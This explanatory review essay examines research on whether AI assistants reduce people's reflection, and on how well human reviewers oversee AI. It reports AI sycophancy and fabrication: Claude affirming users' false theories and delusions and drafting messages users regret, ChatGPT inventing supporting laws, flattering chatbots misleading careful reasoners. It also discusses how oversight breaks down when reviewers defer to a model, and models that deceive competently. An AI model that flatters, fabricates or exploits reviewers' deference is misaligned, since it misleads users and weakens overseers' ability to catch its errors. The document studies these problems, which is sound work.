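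The problem goes beyond one paper. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* reanalysed 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and found that correcting for publication bias cut the average effect by about two thirds, to 0.196 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average student with AI would do better than about 58% of students without it. The true average could plausibly be as low as zero, and individual studies varied so much that a new one could find a large benefit or a large harm.

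Estimates for a single subject can be just as uncertain. For programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pools ten studies and finds an effect of 0.14, which chance could easily explain.

The programming analysis also suggests that results depend on whether students could still use AI during the test. If they could, a high score may reflect only the AI's ability. Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *ChatGPT in education* that studies often define the use of ChatGPT loosely, compare it with a poorly matched alternative, and measure outcomes that have no clear link to lasting learning. If an average across studies included the guarded tutor's practice scores from Turkey, they would count as a huge success for AI, although the students learned no more than their classmates.

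### How little of this measures reflection

Most field studies measure skill or knowledge, and few measure reflection directly. Knowledge doesn't reliably indicate reflection, because a student can forget a formula she thought hard about or remember an explanation she never questioned. Nothing reliable has replaced the retracted meta-analysis's claim about higher-order thinking. Wang and colleagues reviewed research on higher education and found evidence of both stronger and weaker judgment among students who use AI, but most of that evidence cannot show that AI was the cause. They also warn against relying on students' confidence, which can rise along with their dependence on the tool.

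*GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education* is one of the few classroom studies of how students regulate their own thinking. Trainee teachers prepared for class either with AI or by reading. The groups did not differ significantly in self-regulated learning, meaning how well students plan and monitor their own work, and differed only marginally in awareness of critical thinking. The reading group produced better lesson plans. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports a better outcome for disadvantaged students whose AI mentor asked about their strategies and could not give answers. It concludes that this use of AI can support students' control of their own learning, though longer studies are needed to establish whether the effect lasts.

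The messages that students sent in the Turkish trial show more directly what they were doing. Bastani and colleagues sorted the conversations by whether the student had at any point merely repeated the question or asked for the answer. Only a small fraction of conversations with the plain chatbot had no such messages. The share was much larger with the guarded tutor, whose users increasingly tried the problem themselves or asked for help with a step. But these records don't show what students did outside the chat. A student who asked for the answer may then have worked out why it was right, and researchers could have learned whether she did only by asking about her reasoning.

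## Surveys and records of everyday use

In experiments and field trials, researchers decide who gets an AI, so the results show little about how people use assistants in ordinary life or how often they use them carelessly. Surveys and usage records cover many more people and situations. But the people they cover chose when to use AI, so this evidence is better for describing habits than for showing what caused them.

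### What workers say about their own thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three tasks they had done with it, which gave 936 usable examples. For each task, people said whether they had thought critically. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that the AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the AI's output.

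People said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. The odds that they said this were about half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI, and about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in themselves. For example, a 60% chance would become 43% with one more point of confidence in the AI, or 66% with one more point of self-confidence.

This pattern fits the cost-benefit account, in which people check less when they expect the AI to be right. It doesn't show that people check too little, because Lee and colleagues did not measure how good the AI's work was. One participant who asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional never thought about checking the result because the task was simple, and that may have been sensible.

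Some of the reasons people gave for not thinking critically are more worrying than others. Fifty-five people mentioned tasks that seemed trivial, where a missed error would do little harm. Eighty-three mentioned trust in the AI, and 58 mentioned difficulty inspecting its answers, often because they didn't know the subject. Forty-four said they had too little time. One of them, a sales representative, could lose the job by missing a daily quota and so had little time to think about the AI's output.

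Most people also reported that thinking took less effort with AI, but this was least common for evaluation. They reported less effort in 79% of examples for understanding and organising information, and in 55% for evaluating and checking quality. Evaluation took more effort with AI in 16% of examples, compared with about 5% or fewer for every other kind of thinking. In written answers, people described spending less time finding information and more time verifying it. One lawyer had to check the laws ChatGPT cited because it tended to invent ones that supported his argument.

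When people report "less effort", the AI may have removed drudgery and left the thinking to them, or it may have done the thinking itself. Lee and colleagues add that participants sometimes confused an easier task with easier critical thinking, especially when they were happy with the result.

### Heavier users report less reflection

Two other surveys asked whether people who use AI more think less in general. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who used AI more in their coursework reported less reflection (a standardised coefficient of −0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and a weaker need to understand the material (−0.21). A coefficient of −0.66 means that students one standard deviation above average in AI use were, on average, about two-thirds of a standard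 deviation below average in reflection. The paper gives an interval of 0.09 to 0.34 around the −0.21 estimate, so one of the two has the wrong sign. The error seems to be in the interval, because the quartile comparison also shows need for understanding falling as use rises.

Students who trusted AI more, were more enthusiastic about technology, were more comfortable with risk or felt more confident with computers also used AI more, and heavier use went with less reported reflection. Experience with AI didn't protect against this pattern. That counts against the hope that students will become less careless as they get to know the tools, although a one-time survey can't show how individual students change as they gain experience.

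Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and reports that those who used AI tools more had lower critical thinking scores. The strength of this relationship is unclear because one table gives the correlation as −0.49 and another gives it as −0.68. AI use would account for about 24% of the variation in scores under the first figure and 46% under the second. The smaller figure may not describe the whole score, because the text gives −0.494 as the correlation with a single item about evaluating sources.

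The paper has more serious problems:

- It drew on a standard test of critical thinking that has 50 questions, but the whole questionnaire had only 23, and most of them used a scale of agreement or frequency. The scores must therefore depend largely on how people described themselves.
- Gerlich recruited people through social media, and almost half of them had doctorates.
- The analysis that is meant to compare critical thinking across levels of AI use has no row for AI use. Its figures for education are the same as those in a separate analysis of how often people did "deep thinking activities", although two different outcomes should not give identical results.
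- Gerlich concludes that cognitive offloading partly explains why heavy users score lower. But AI use and offloading correlate at 0.89 in one of the tables, so the survey can barely tell them apart.

Gerlich's *Correction*, which the journal published in September 2025, replaced a duplicated table and said the conclusions were unaffected. The identical education figures remain in the corrected version. Until someone reanalyses the data, the survey adds little to the evidence from Choudhuri and colleagues.

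### Handing over the thinking or building on the answer

Measuring only how often people use AI doesn't distinguish someone who copies an essay from AI from someone who asks it for objections to her own draft. In *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) separate these two kinds of use. In dependent offloading, people let the AI do the core thinking and accept its output with little evaluation. In autonomous offloading, they use the output as a starting point and compare it with their own reasoning.

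The survey followed 589 people, mostly Chinese university students, over three rounds two weeks apart. In the first round they described how they used AI, in the second they rated its immediate benefits, and in the third they rated their own abilities. The table shows how each kind of offloading correlated with the later ratings.

| Later self-rating | Dependent offloading | Autonomous offloading |
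|---|---|---|
| AI saves time and effort (round two) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Can do similar tasks without AI | −0.23 | 0.20 |
| Creativity | −0.13 | 0.21 |
| Thinks deeply about information | −0.16 | 0.28 |
| Reaches own conclusions | −0.30 | 0.14 |

People found both kinds of use equally helpful at the time, but the two were associated with opposite ratings of their own abilities. If the ratings are accurate, people can't tell which kind of use is good for them from how useful the AI feels. The two kinds were almost uncorrelated (0.08), so the same person may do both, perhaps copying a routine email and then arguing with the AI about a thesis.

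The correlations are modest. The largest, −0.30, accounts for only 9% of the variation in how far people said they reached their own conclusions. Some of the questions also overlap. Someone who agrees that they use AI suggestions "as a starting point for my own thinking" will probably also agree, four weeks later, that they think deeply about information. Both answers may reflect the same habit rather than a habit and its effect.

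It may also be hard to separate good use from bad in practice, because advanced users are not necessarily autonomous. In *When Thinking Is Outsourced*, Si, Qi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 353 Chinese students and found that those who handed over more sophisticated work to AI also reported giving up more of their intellectual independence. About a quarter of the students combined deep use with high dependence.

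### How the same correlation could arise without any harm

All of these correlations could exist even if AI had no effect on anyone's thinking. Suppose 100 strong reasoners score 80 on a test and 100 weaker reasoners score 60. AI changes nobody's score, but weaker reasoners find it more useful, so 70 of them become heavy users, compared with 30 of the strong reasoners. Heavy users would then average 66 and everyone else 74.

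| | Strong reasoners (score 80) | Weaker reasoners (score 60) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI users | 30 | 70 | 66 |
| Light AI users | 70 | 30 | 74 |

In this example, heavy users score eight points lower on average, and the correlation between heavy use and test scores is −0.40, almost exactly the coefficient Choudhuri and colleagues found for critical thinking. But here weaker reasoning leads to AI use, not the other way round (reverse causation).

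A third factor could also cause both AI use and less reflection. The sales representative with the quota uses AI to save time and has little time to reflect. Without AI, that person might have sent the first draft that came to mind. In Gerlich's survey, younger people used AI more and had lower scores, but their scores may have been lower before they used it.

Surveying people several times solves this problem only if the first round also measures the outcome. Zhu and colleagues asked about independent judgment only in the third round. People who rated their judgment poorly in that round may have already felt that way four weeks earlier and depended on AI for that reason. The researchers accept that they can't rule this out. To do so, they would need to ask about judgment in every round and test whether people's use of AI predicts later changes in their judgment.

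The work survey partly addresses this problem because each person described several tasks. Comparing tasks within one worker removes fixed differences between people, such as general reasoning ability, but not differences between the tasks. A simple task gives people more confidence in the AI and less to think about, so more confidence could go with less thinking even within one person.

### When the same person supplies every answer

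In most of these surveys, people reported their own AI use and rated their own thinking. Any habit of answering that affects both answers can create a correlation between them, a problem known as shared-method bias. For example, a student who wants to seem conscientious may understate her use of AI and overstate how much she reflects.

Even a little of this bias can matter. If one such habit accounts for a fifth of the variation in each of two otherwise unrelated scales, and pushes their scores in opposite directions, the scales will show a correlation of −0.20, which is about as large as several of the results from Zhu and colleagues.

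Both Choudhuri and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues checked whether a single factor could explain most of the variation in answers, and found that it could not. In the student survey, the strongest single factor explained 26.6% of the variation, below the usual warning level of 50%. The bias is therefore unlikely to have produced all the results, but it could still be large enough to produce the weaker correlations. It probably can't explain all of the −0.66 for reflection. The two-week gaps in the survey by Zhu and colleagues reduce the influence of passing moods, but a wish to seem conscientious can last much longer.

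People also have trouble judging their own thinking, because they cannot remember doubts that never occurred to them. People who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong, for example, found it easier than those who got it right. Lee and colleagues tried to get around this by asking about actions that signal critical thinking, such as comparing an answer with an official manual. But they introduced the idea with examples as easy as checking the tone of an email, so the 59% may include a lot of light proofreading.

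Self-ratings could err in either direction. Someone who reflects carefully may notice more of her own lapses and give herself a lower score, while someone who copies fluent answers all day may feel unusually capable. These surveys are therefore useful evidence of how people see their own thinking and why they say they skip checks. The randomized tests of unaided performance are better evidence on whether AI weakens thinking.

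### A week of conversations with Claude

Records of use contain what people actually typed, so they do not depend on memory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from about a week in December 2025. They looked for three types of what they call "disempowerment potential": a conversation could lead people to believe false things, to make judgments that did not reflect their own values, or to act in ways that did not reflect those values.

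| Type | A severe case | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | Agreeing with what the user already believes |
| Value judgment distortion | The user routinely leaves moral judgments to the AI | Verdicts on the character of people in the user's life |
| Action distortion | The user leaves decisions in many areas of life to the AI | Complete scripts, such as messages to a partner |

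To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations, and the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations. A small Claude model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion daily. The other two types were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

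The rate also varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, as did about 5% of those about health and a similar share of those about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The low overall rate therefore partly reflects how much people use Claude to write code.

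These figures are less precise than the size of the sample suggests. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the conversations it rated as severe reality distortion. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as exact.

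### Delegation in the flagged conversations

The conversations about values and actions come closest to showing that people hand over their thinking. Users asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and Claude told them that a partner was toxic or wrote the exact message to send. Users rarely pushed back, though they did somewhat more often when Claude proposed an action than when it passed a moral judgment. The researchers selected these conversations for signs of delegation, so the sample doesn't show how often people question Claude's replies in general.

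In conversations that distorted people's beliefs, the user typically proposed a theory, such as that colleagues were spying on them, and then built on the AI's agreement. The AI seldom invented facts. Someone who develops a theory this way over 50 messages may be putting in a great deal of effort, much as in the simulations where a flattering chatbot misleads even a careful reasoner. These records therefore can't be used to count how often AI crowds out deliberation.

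Some conversations included signs that the person had already acted on the AI's advice or adopted a false belief. Signs of a distorted action appeared in 0.018% of conversations and signs of a distorted belief in 0.048%. The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report how things turned out. People who had sent messages the AI wrote sometimes regretted it at once, saying "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Most people who had adopted false beliefs kept them.

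### More cases over time, and better ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

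The rate could have risen without people delegating more. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 50 worrying ones and 400 complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the total falls to 700, and the same 50 conversations rise from 5% to about 7% of it. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. People did ask more about sensitive topics, but the rate also rose within those topics, so a change of subject can't explain the whole increase. New Claude models came out at about the same time, but the increase was gradual, which suggests they were not the only cause.

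For all three types, users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations in general. Approval was also above average when people showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values, presumably because many of them already regretted it. People seem to mark an assistant down only for harm they notice, which matters if developers train models on user approval.

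The ratings do not show that people liked the delegation itself, because each rating covered a whole conversation. A user in distress, for example, may have been grateful for a warm reply. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated an assistant that asked what they thought.

### Requests without thoughts

A usage record, like the students' messages in the Turkish trial, shows what a person asked for but not what they thought before or afterwards. The tenant with the scuffed floor might spend an evening reading the tenancy rules, then ask for a whole letter to her landlord and reply "Perfect" to the draft. Another might ask five probing questions, which looks like careful thought, and then believe every answer.

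Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation on its own, so they could not see whether someone came back the next day with doubts. They studied only Claude, whose users and behaviour may differ from those of other assistants. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Anthropic's models did the rating. The researchers published their instructions to the models, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their own records.

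Records of AI use cover only people who used AI, so they can't show whether those people would have deliberated without it. To fill this gap, Lee and colleagues asked workers to compare doing each task with AI to doing it without, but the answers rely on workers' guesses about what they would have done.

Developers could supply the missing comparison. Lee and colleagues suggest combining usage data with short surveys inside the tool, which would at least show what people were thinking when they accepted an answer. A company could also have the assistant ask for the user's own view before replying to a random share of questions. If users then questioned more of its answers or opened more of its sources than when it replied immediately, that would be evidence from everyday use that immediate answers reduce checking. The company would still need a group without the assistant to learn how much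 users would have deliberated on their own.

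## What the evidence means for human oversight of AI

Developers and regulators count on people to catch AI systems' mistakes. If an available AI answer crowds out a reviewer's own thinking, the reviewer will approve those mistakes, and the approval will make them look safe. Most experiments so far have measured how an AI affects the person using it. For oversight, we also need to know whether a reviewer working with an AI lets fewer mistakes through than the AI would alone.

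### Supervising a system that knows more

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to study this problem with existing models, based on Ajeya Cotra's "sandwiching" proposal. Researchers choose a task on which the model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts grade the results at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model, and doctors would then check it.

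Debate is one proposed method of scalable oversight. Two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, and a human judge picks the winner. Its proponents hope that each side will expose the other's errors, so that the judge can recognise a right answer he or she could not have found alone.

All such methods assume that the human judge contributes something. On a question of fact, a judge who can overrule an AI improves on it only by sometimes being right where the AI is wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, the final accuracy is

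p + (1 − p) × c − p × d

where c is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the judge corrects and d is the share of its right answers that the judge spoils. The judge helps only if c / d is greater than p / (1 − p). For an AI that is right 75% of the time, the judge must be more than three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. For an AI that is right 99% of the time, the ratio is 99, so a judge who corrects half of its errors must spoil fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers.

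A judge who accepts every answer has a c and a d of zero, so the final accuracy equals the AI's own. That accuracy may be high even though the judge has provided no oversight.

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, which is often wrong for safety. If approving a harmful action is 50 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the required ratio for the 99% AI falls from 99 to about two. A reviewer who raises many false alarms can then be worth having, as long as they are still checking.

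### An early success

Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest method, letting people chat with the model. One test used exam questions from specialised subjects. The other used questions about a 5,000-word story, with only five minutes to answer, so that nobody could read it all. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and another 100 without.

In both tests, people working with the model did better than either did alone. With the model's help, people got 75.4% of the exam questions right, compared with 57.2% on their own, while the model alone got 65.6% with the best prompting method. On the stories, people got 76.8% with the model's help and 48.6% on their own, while the model alone got 66.9%.

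The experiment was small. Five people took each of the two tests, and the researchers left out the top scorer on each because that person did better unaided than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible for someone supervising a superhuman system. They were still overconfident. When the group's combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence (99%), it was right 81% of the time.

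In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and offered a less hopeful explanation, that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, so longer questioning did not go with better answers. This is weak evidence by itself, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes.

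A rough calculation suggests that this simple strategy would have been enough. There were four options per question, so someone who scores 57.2% alone could know about 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If that person keeps the known answers and takes the model's for everything else, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, the score is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

which is almost exactly what people with the assistant achieved. The same calculation for the stories gives 72%, about five points less than they achieved. People there probably did some real checking, and they had a text to check against. Several asked the model for a quote and then searched for it in the story.

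The strategy is sensible, but it will help less as models improve. Its benefit is the share of answers that people know multiplied by the model's error rate. Here, that benefit is 18 percentage points. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same people would add about two percentage points.

### Reviewers who did worse than the model

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that few participants could answer from memory, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. They gave their own estimate first, then questioned a model for as long as they liked and answered again. They knew the model was usually right, but not that its initial answer was right on exactly three of their four questions.

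People were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's initial answers.

Over the conversation, the estimated probability that people gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. By the Bayesian benchmark used earlier for the tenant, someone who knew only the model's record should have settled on 0.75, or 0.77 given a slight initial lean towards its answer. So people trusted the model slightly too much on average, though 0.81 may overstate their trust because the averaging method gives extra weight to people who were nearly certain.

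People trusted the model too much and still did worse than it did, because they failed to correct most of its wrong answers and also replaced some of its right ones. The model's initial answer was wrong in 192 cases, and people ended up right in 72 of them (38%). The overall accuracy implies that they ended up wrong in about 18% of the cases where the model had been right. Since the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, these errors lowered accuracy by about 13 points, while the corrections raised it by about nine.

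Some of the 72 successes owed little to the reviewer. In 20, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several of its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

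Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made them more accurate when the model's initial answer was wrong, although that comparison was exploratory. Overall, they scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that chance could explain. They also moved less towards the model's answer, which made their stated probabilities less accurate because the model was usually right.

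The second study gave reviewers much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then research the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also got a list of AI-written questions to look into. The list didn't help (73% correct with it, 74% without it), perhaps because experts judged only about 40% of its questions useful.

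People were more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true in a later wave of participants who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. People may have taken support for any one of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. Or the web pages may have been misleading on the questions the AI got wrong, since the AI had probably learned from similar pages.

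A group that researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answer could help separate these explanations, but the one in this study had only ten people. They got 73% right, the same as the people with the AI. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer held good researchers back, but the result is a reason to repeat the comparison with more people.

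### Giving people the cases the AI is unsure about

Even if people can't improve on an AI in general, they might still do so on the cases that are hardest for it. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by having people and an AI fact-checker judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The AI fact-checker rated 87.7% of them correctly, and people rated 75.1% correctly.

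The AI fact-checker rated each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of those ratings that agreed. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is modest, about 1.6 points (0.15 × 10.8), because the human vote was used for only 15% of the sentences. It may be slightly inflated, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same data.

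Jain and colleagues then gave raters different parts of the fact-checker's work on these hard sentences. The table shows how accurate individual raters were. The last figure in the bottom row follows from the study's averages.

| What raters saw | All hard sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
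| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The AI's verdicts and reasoning helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. The quotes were copied word for word from web pages and left raters to draw their own conclusions, so they could still be useful when the AI had misinterpreted them. A bare verdict, with no reasoning or confidence score, did not cause a statistically significant loss. The overreliance therefore seems to come from combining a verdict with something that makes it look well founded.

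The full output did about seven points better than quotes alone when the AI was right and about 19 points worse when it was wrong. Showing quotes without the verdict is therefore better only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. Its accuracy was below that threshold on these hard sentences but would not be on the easy ones.

When raters who had seen the quotes judged the hard sentences, the combination of people and AI reached 91.3%. Practice may explain much of this further gain, because the researchers opened that round to people who had done the task before. In a later round, the combination reached 90.3% when practised raters had no help and 90.5% when they had the quotes.

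Practised raters got 74.1% of the hard sentences right on their own, but only 70.0% when they saw the AI's full output with a confidence score. Without the score, the full output had no statistically significant effect. The same AI was still right about 60% of the time. As raters improve, they make fewer mistakes that the AI could correct and more correct judgments that it could overturn.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach on a wider range of questions, including science problems, long stories and attempts to detect deception. GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right, and a majority vote of human raters got 49.9%. The best way of combining the two got 69.3%, which is 0.4 points better than the model alone, or about four questions out of 952. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

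People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Someone who always knew whom to trust could therefore have reached 77.8% accuracy, but the AI's confidence was a poor guide to when to trust people instead. On the deception tasks, its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. This is a serious problem for oversight, because human reviewers may help most on those tasks. On one of them, people did slightly better than the AI (83.3% against 81.7%), and they tended to notice social manipulation while the AI tended to notice technical threats.

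Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two likeliest answers to the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though chance could explain the smaller gain. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers were no less accurate than people without help. Xu and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of overreliance, but they show only that people failed to catch the AI's mistakes, not that it led them to abandon right answers.

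Another method had an AI split each question into smaller ones and gave people the parts the AI was unsure about. It failed completely on deception. When the conversation under review was about gardening, for instance, the smaller questions were also about gardening, and none addressed whether the AI in that conversation was behaving suspiciously. An AI that divides up the work of oversight can therefore leave out the most important question.

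### When the help outweighed the harm

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from court work. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The Los Angeles court's attorneys spend about four minutes checking each debt-collection case against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused it.

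Sixty-six law students then reviewed cases, with or without an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and linked to supporting passages in the case files. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about a quarter less time. They sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Overall, they gained more accuracy from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones.

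These students saw verdicts and reasoning, which had misled Jain's raters. One likely difference is that the students' assistant was much more accurate, at about 93%. Another is that its answers were easier to check. A student could open the cited page in a fixed set of files and see whether it gave the date of the last payment, whereas a fact-checker on the open web has to decide which sources to believe. The largest time savings came mainly on requirements that involved searching many pages for a specific fact.

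The court's attorneys have less time per case than the ten minutes the students had, so they might check less. They also have more experience, which could help them spot errors or could give them more to lose, as with Jain's practised raters.

| Study | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Bowman and colleagues, stories | 49% | 67% | 77% |
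| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Jain and colleagues, hard cases to people with quotes | 75% | 88% | 91% |
| Xu and colleagues | 50% | 69% | 69% |
| Worledge and colleagues, average of seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |

In every row, people did better with the AI than without it. The last two columns show whether people improved on the AI's own performance, with mixed results. In the court study, the students did about one point better than the assistant alone, which could be chance. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that the AI helped the students than that they supervised it well. That may be enough for a court, since a judge has to make the decision anyway.

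A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear effect in either direction. The average doesn't rule out designs that work well, but it suggests that putting people in charge of an AI that is better than they are will not usually improve its accuracy unless someone has worked out which errors they are meant to catch.

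### Debates with human judges

Debate is meant to help with this problem because it gives the judge a reason to doubt each answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges answered questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries before and after a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy among judges who instead heard a single expert argue for one answer went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

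The judges in the debates started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve, but they also finished nine points higher. On related subtopics, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which is still far too low for dependable supervision. The paper presents this rise as a sign that the benefit carries over, but chance could easily explain it.

Earlier experiments also favoured debate over a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that these experiments typically assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, and that human advisers often misled judges by obscuring the relevant evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that this can make the single adviser artificially weak, because it may have to defend an answer it would not have chosen. An AI that chooses its own answer is usually right, so simply agreeing with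 it is a much harder baseline to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method had beaten that baseline with a modern model.

Debate also seems to work best when the debaters can see and quote from something the judge can't see, such as a passage of text. Jain's raters, by contrast, could look things up for themselves. When they saw two opposing fact-checks of the same sentence, they did not over-rely on either, but they were no more accurate than raters without help. Many raters may have ignored the fact-checks because together they were twice as long as any other form of help. The paired arguments in Recchia's first study also made people harder to mislead without clearly making them better at finding the truth.

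### Designing the reviewer's job

Having reviewers form a judgment before they see the AI's answer is the most obvious safeguard, but it may not be enough. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people and AI did worse together when the AI's answer came first. However, everyone in both of Recchia's studies gave an estimate first, and they still deferred to the model. Most of them had little idea of the answer, so they had little reason to stick with their estimates. A first judgment probably needs research behind it, and results from the ten people who did their research without the AI show that this can sometimes help. An experiment could test this by showing half of the reviewers the AI's answer before their research and the other half after it.

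Hiding the AI's answer will not always be possible. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who has to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human values. The reviewer already knows what the model claims, and may be inclined to believe the claim because the model is usually right about other things.

Reviewers also need help that they can check. On hard cases, this means showing them the evidence without the AI's verdict, at least until they have reached their own. On easy cases, a verdict with a link to the exact passage may be better and quicker. No experiment here compared showing the evidence before the verdict with showing both at once, so that would be a natural next step.

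Measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes is also important, but it is difficult when the AI is very accurate. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer will see only about 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and nobody may know which cases those are. An organisation could plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewer catches. Planting errors in another 1% of cases would give 100 known errors per 10,000 cases, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

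Planting errors in the AI's output could also keep reviewers alert, because checking would be more likely to find a mistake. This fits the cost-benefit account, but none of these experiments tested planted errors as a safeguard. The planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, since a reviewer who learns to spot obvious fakes may still miss subtle real ones.

Some oversight methods can't offer any guarantee without such measurements. The one in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* relies on a person carrying out a series of checks. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly, and each user of the method must supply both figures. Suppose a false claim gets past a single check 40% of the time. With three checks that fail independently of each other, it gets past all of them about 6% of the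 time (0.4³). But if the person has stopped thinking and approves everything, all three checks fail together and the false claim always gets through.

Planted errors can also give reviewers feedback. Jones and colleagues found that people became warier of a bad assistant only when they learned the right answers. Supervisors of a very capable AI often won't know the right answers, but they will know them for the cases they planted. Paying people for accuracy seems to be less effective. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a bonus for accuracy did not reduce overreliance on verdicts.

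Practice may improve reviewers' accuracy more than AI help does. The accuracy of Jain's unaided raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds, though part of the rise may have come from better raters staying on. This was a larger gain than any form of AI help produced on the hard sentences. Reviewers who always work with an AI's verdict might never get that practice, so it could be worth having them judge some cases unaided even when the AI is more accurate. Organisations would also have to keep testing the help they provide, because help that suits a beginner can harm the same person a few months later.

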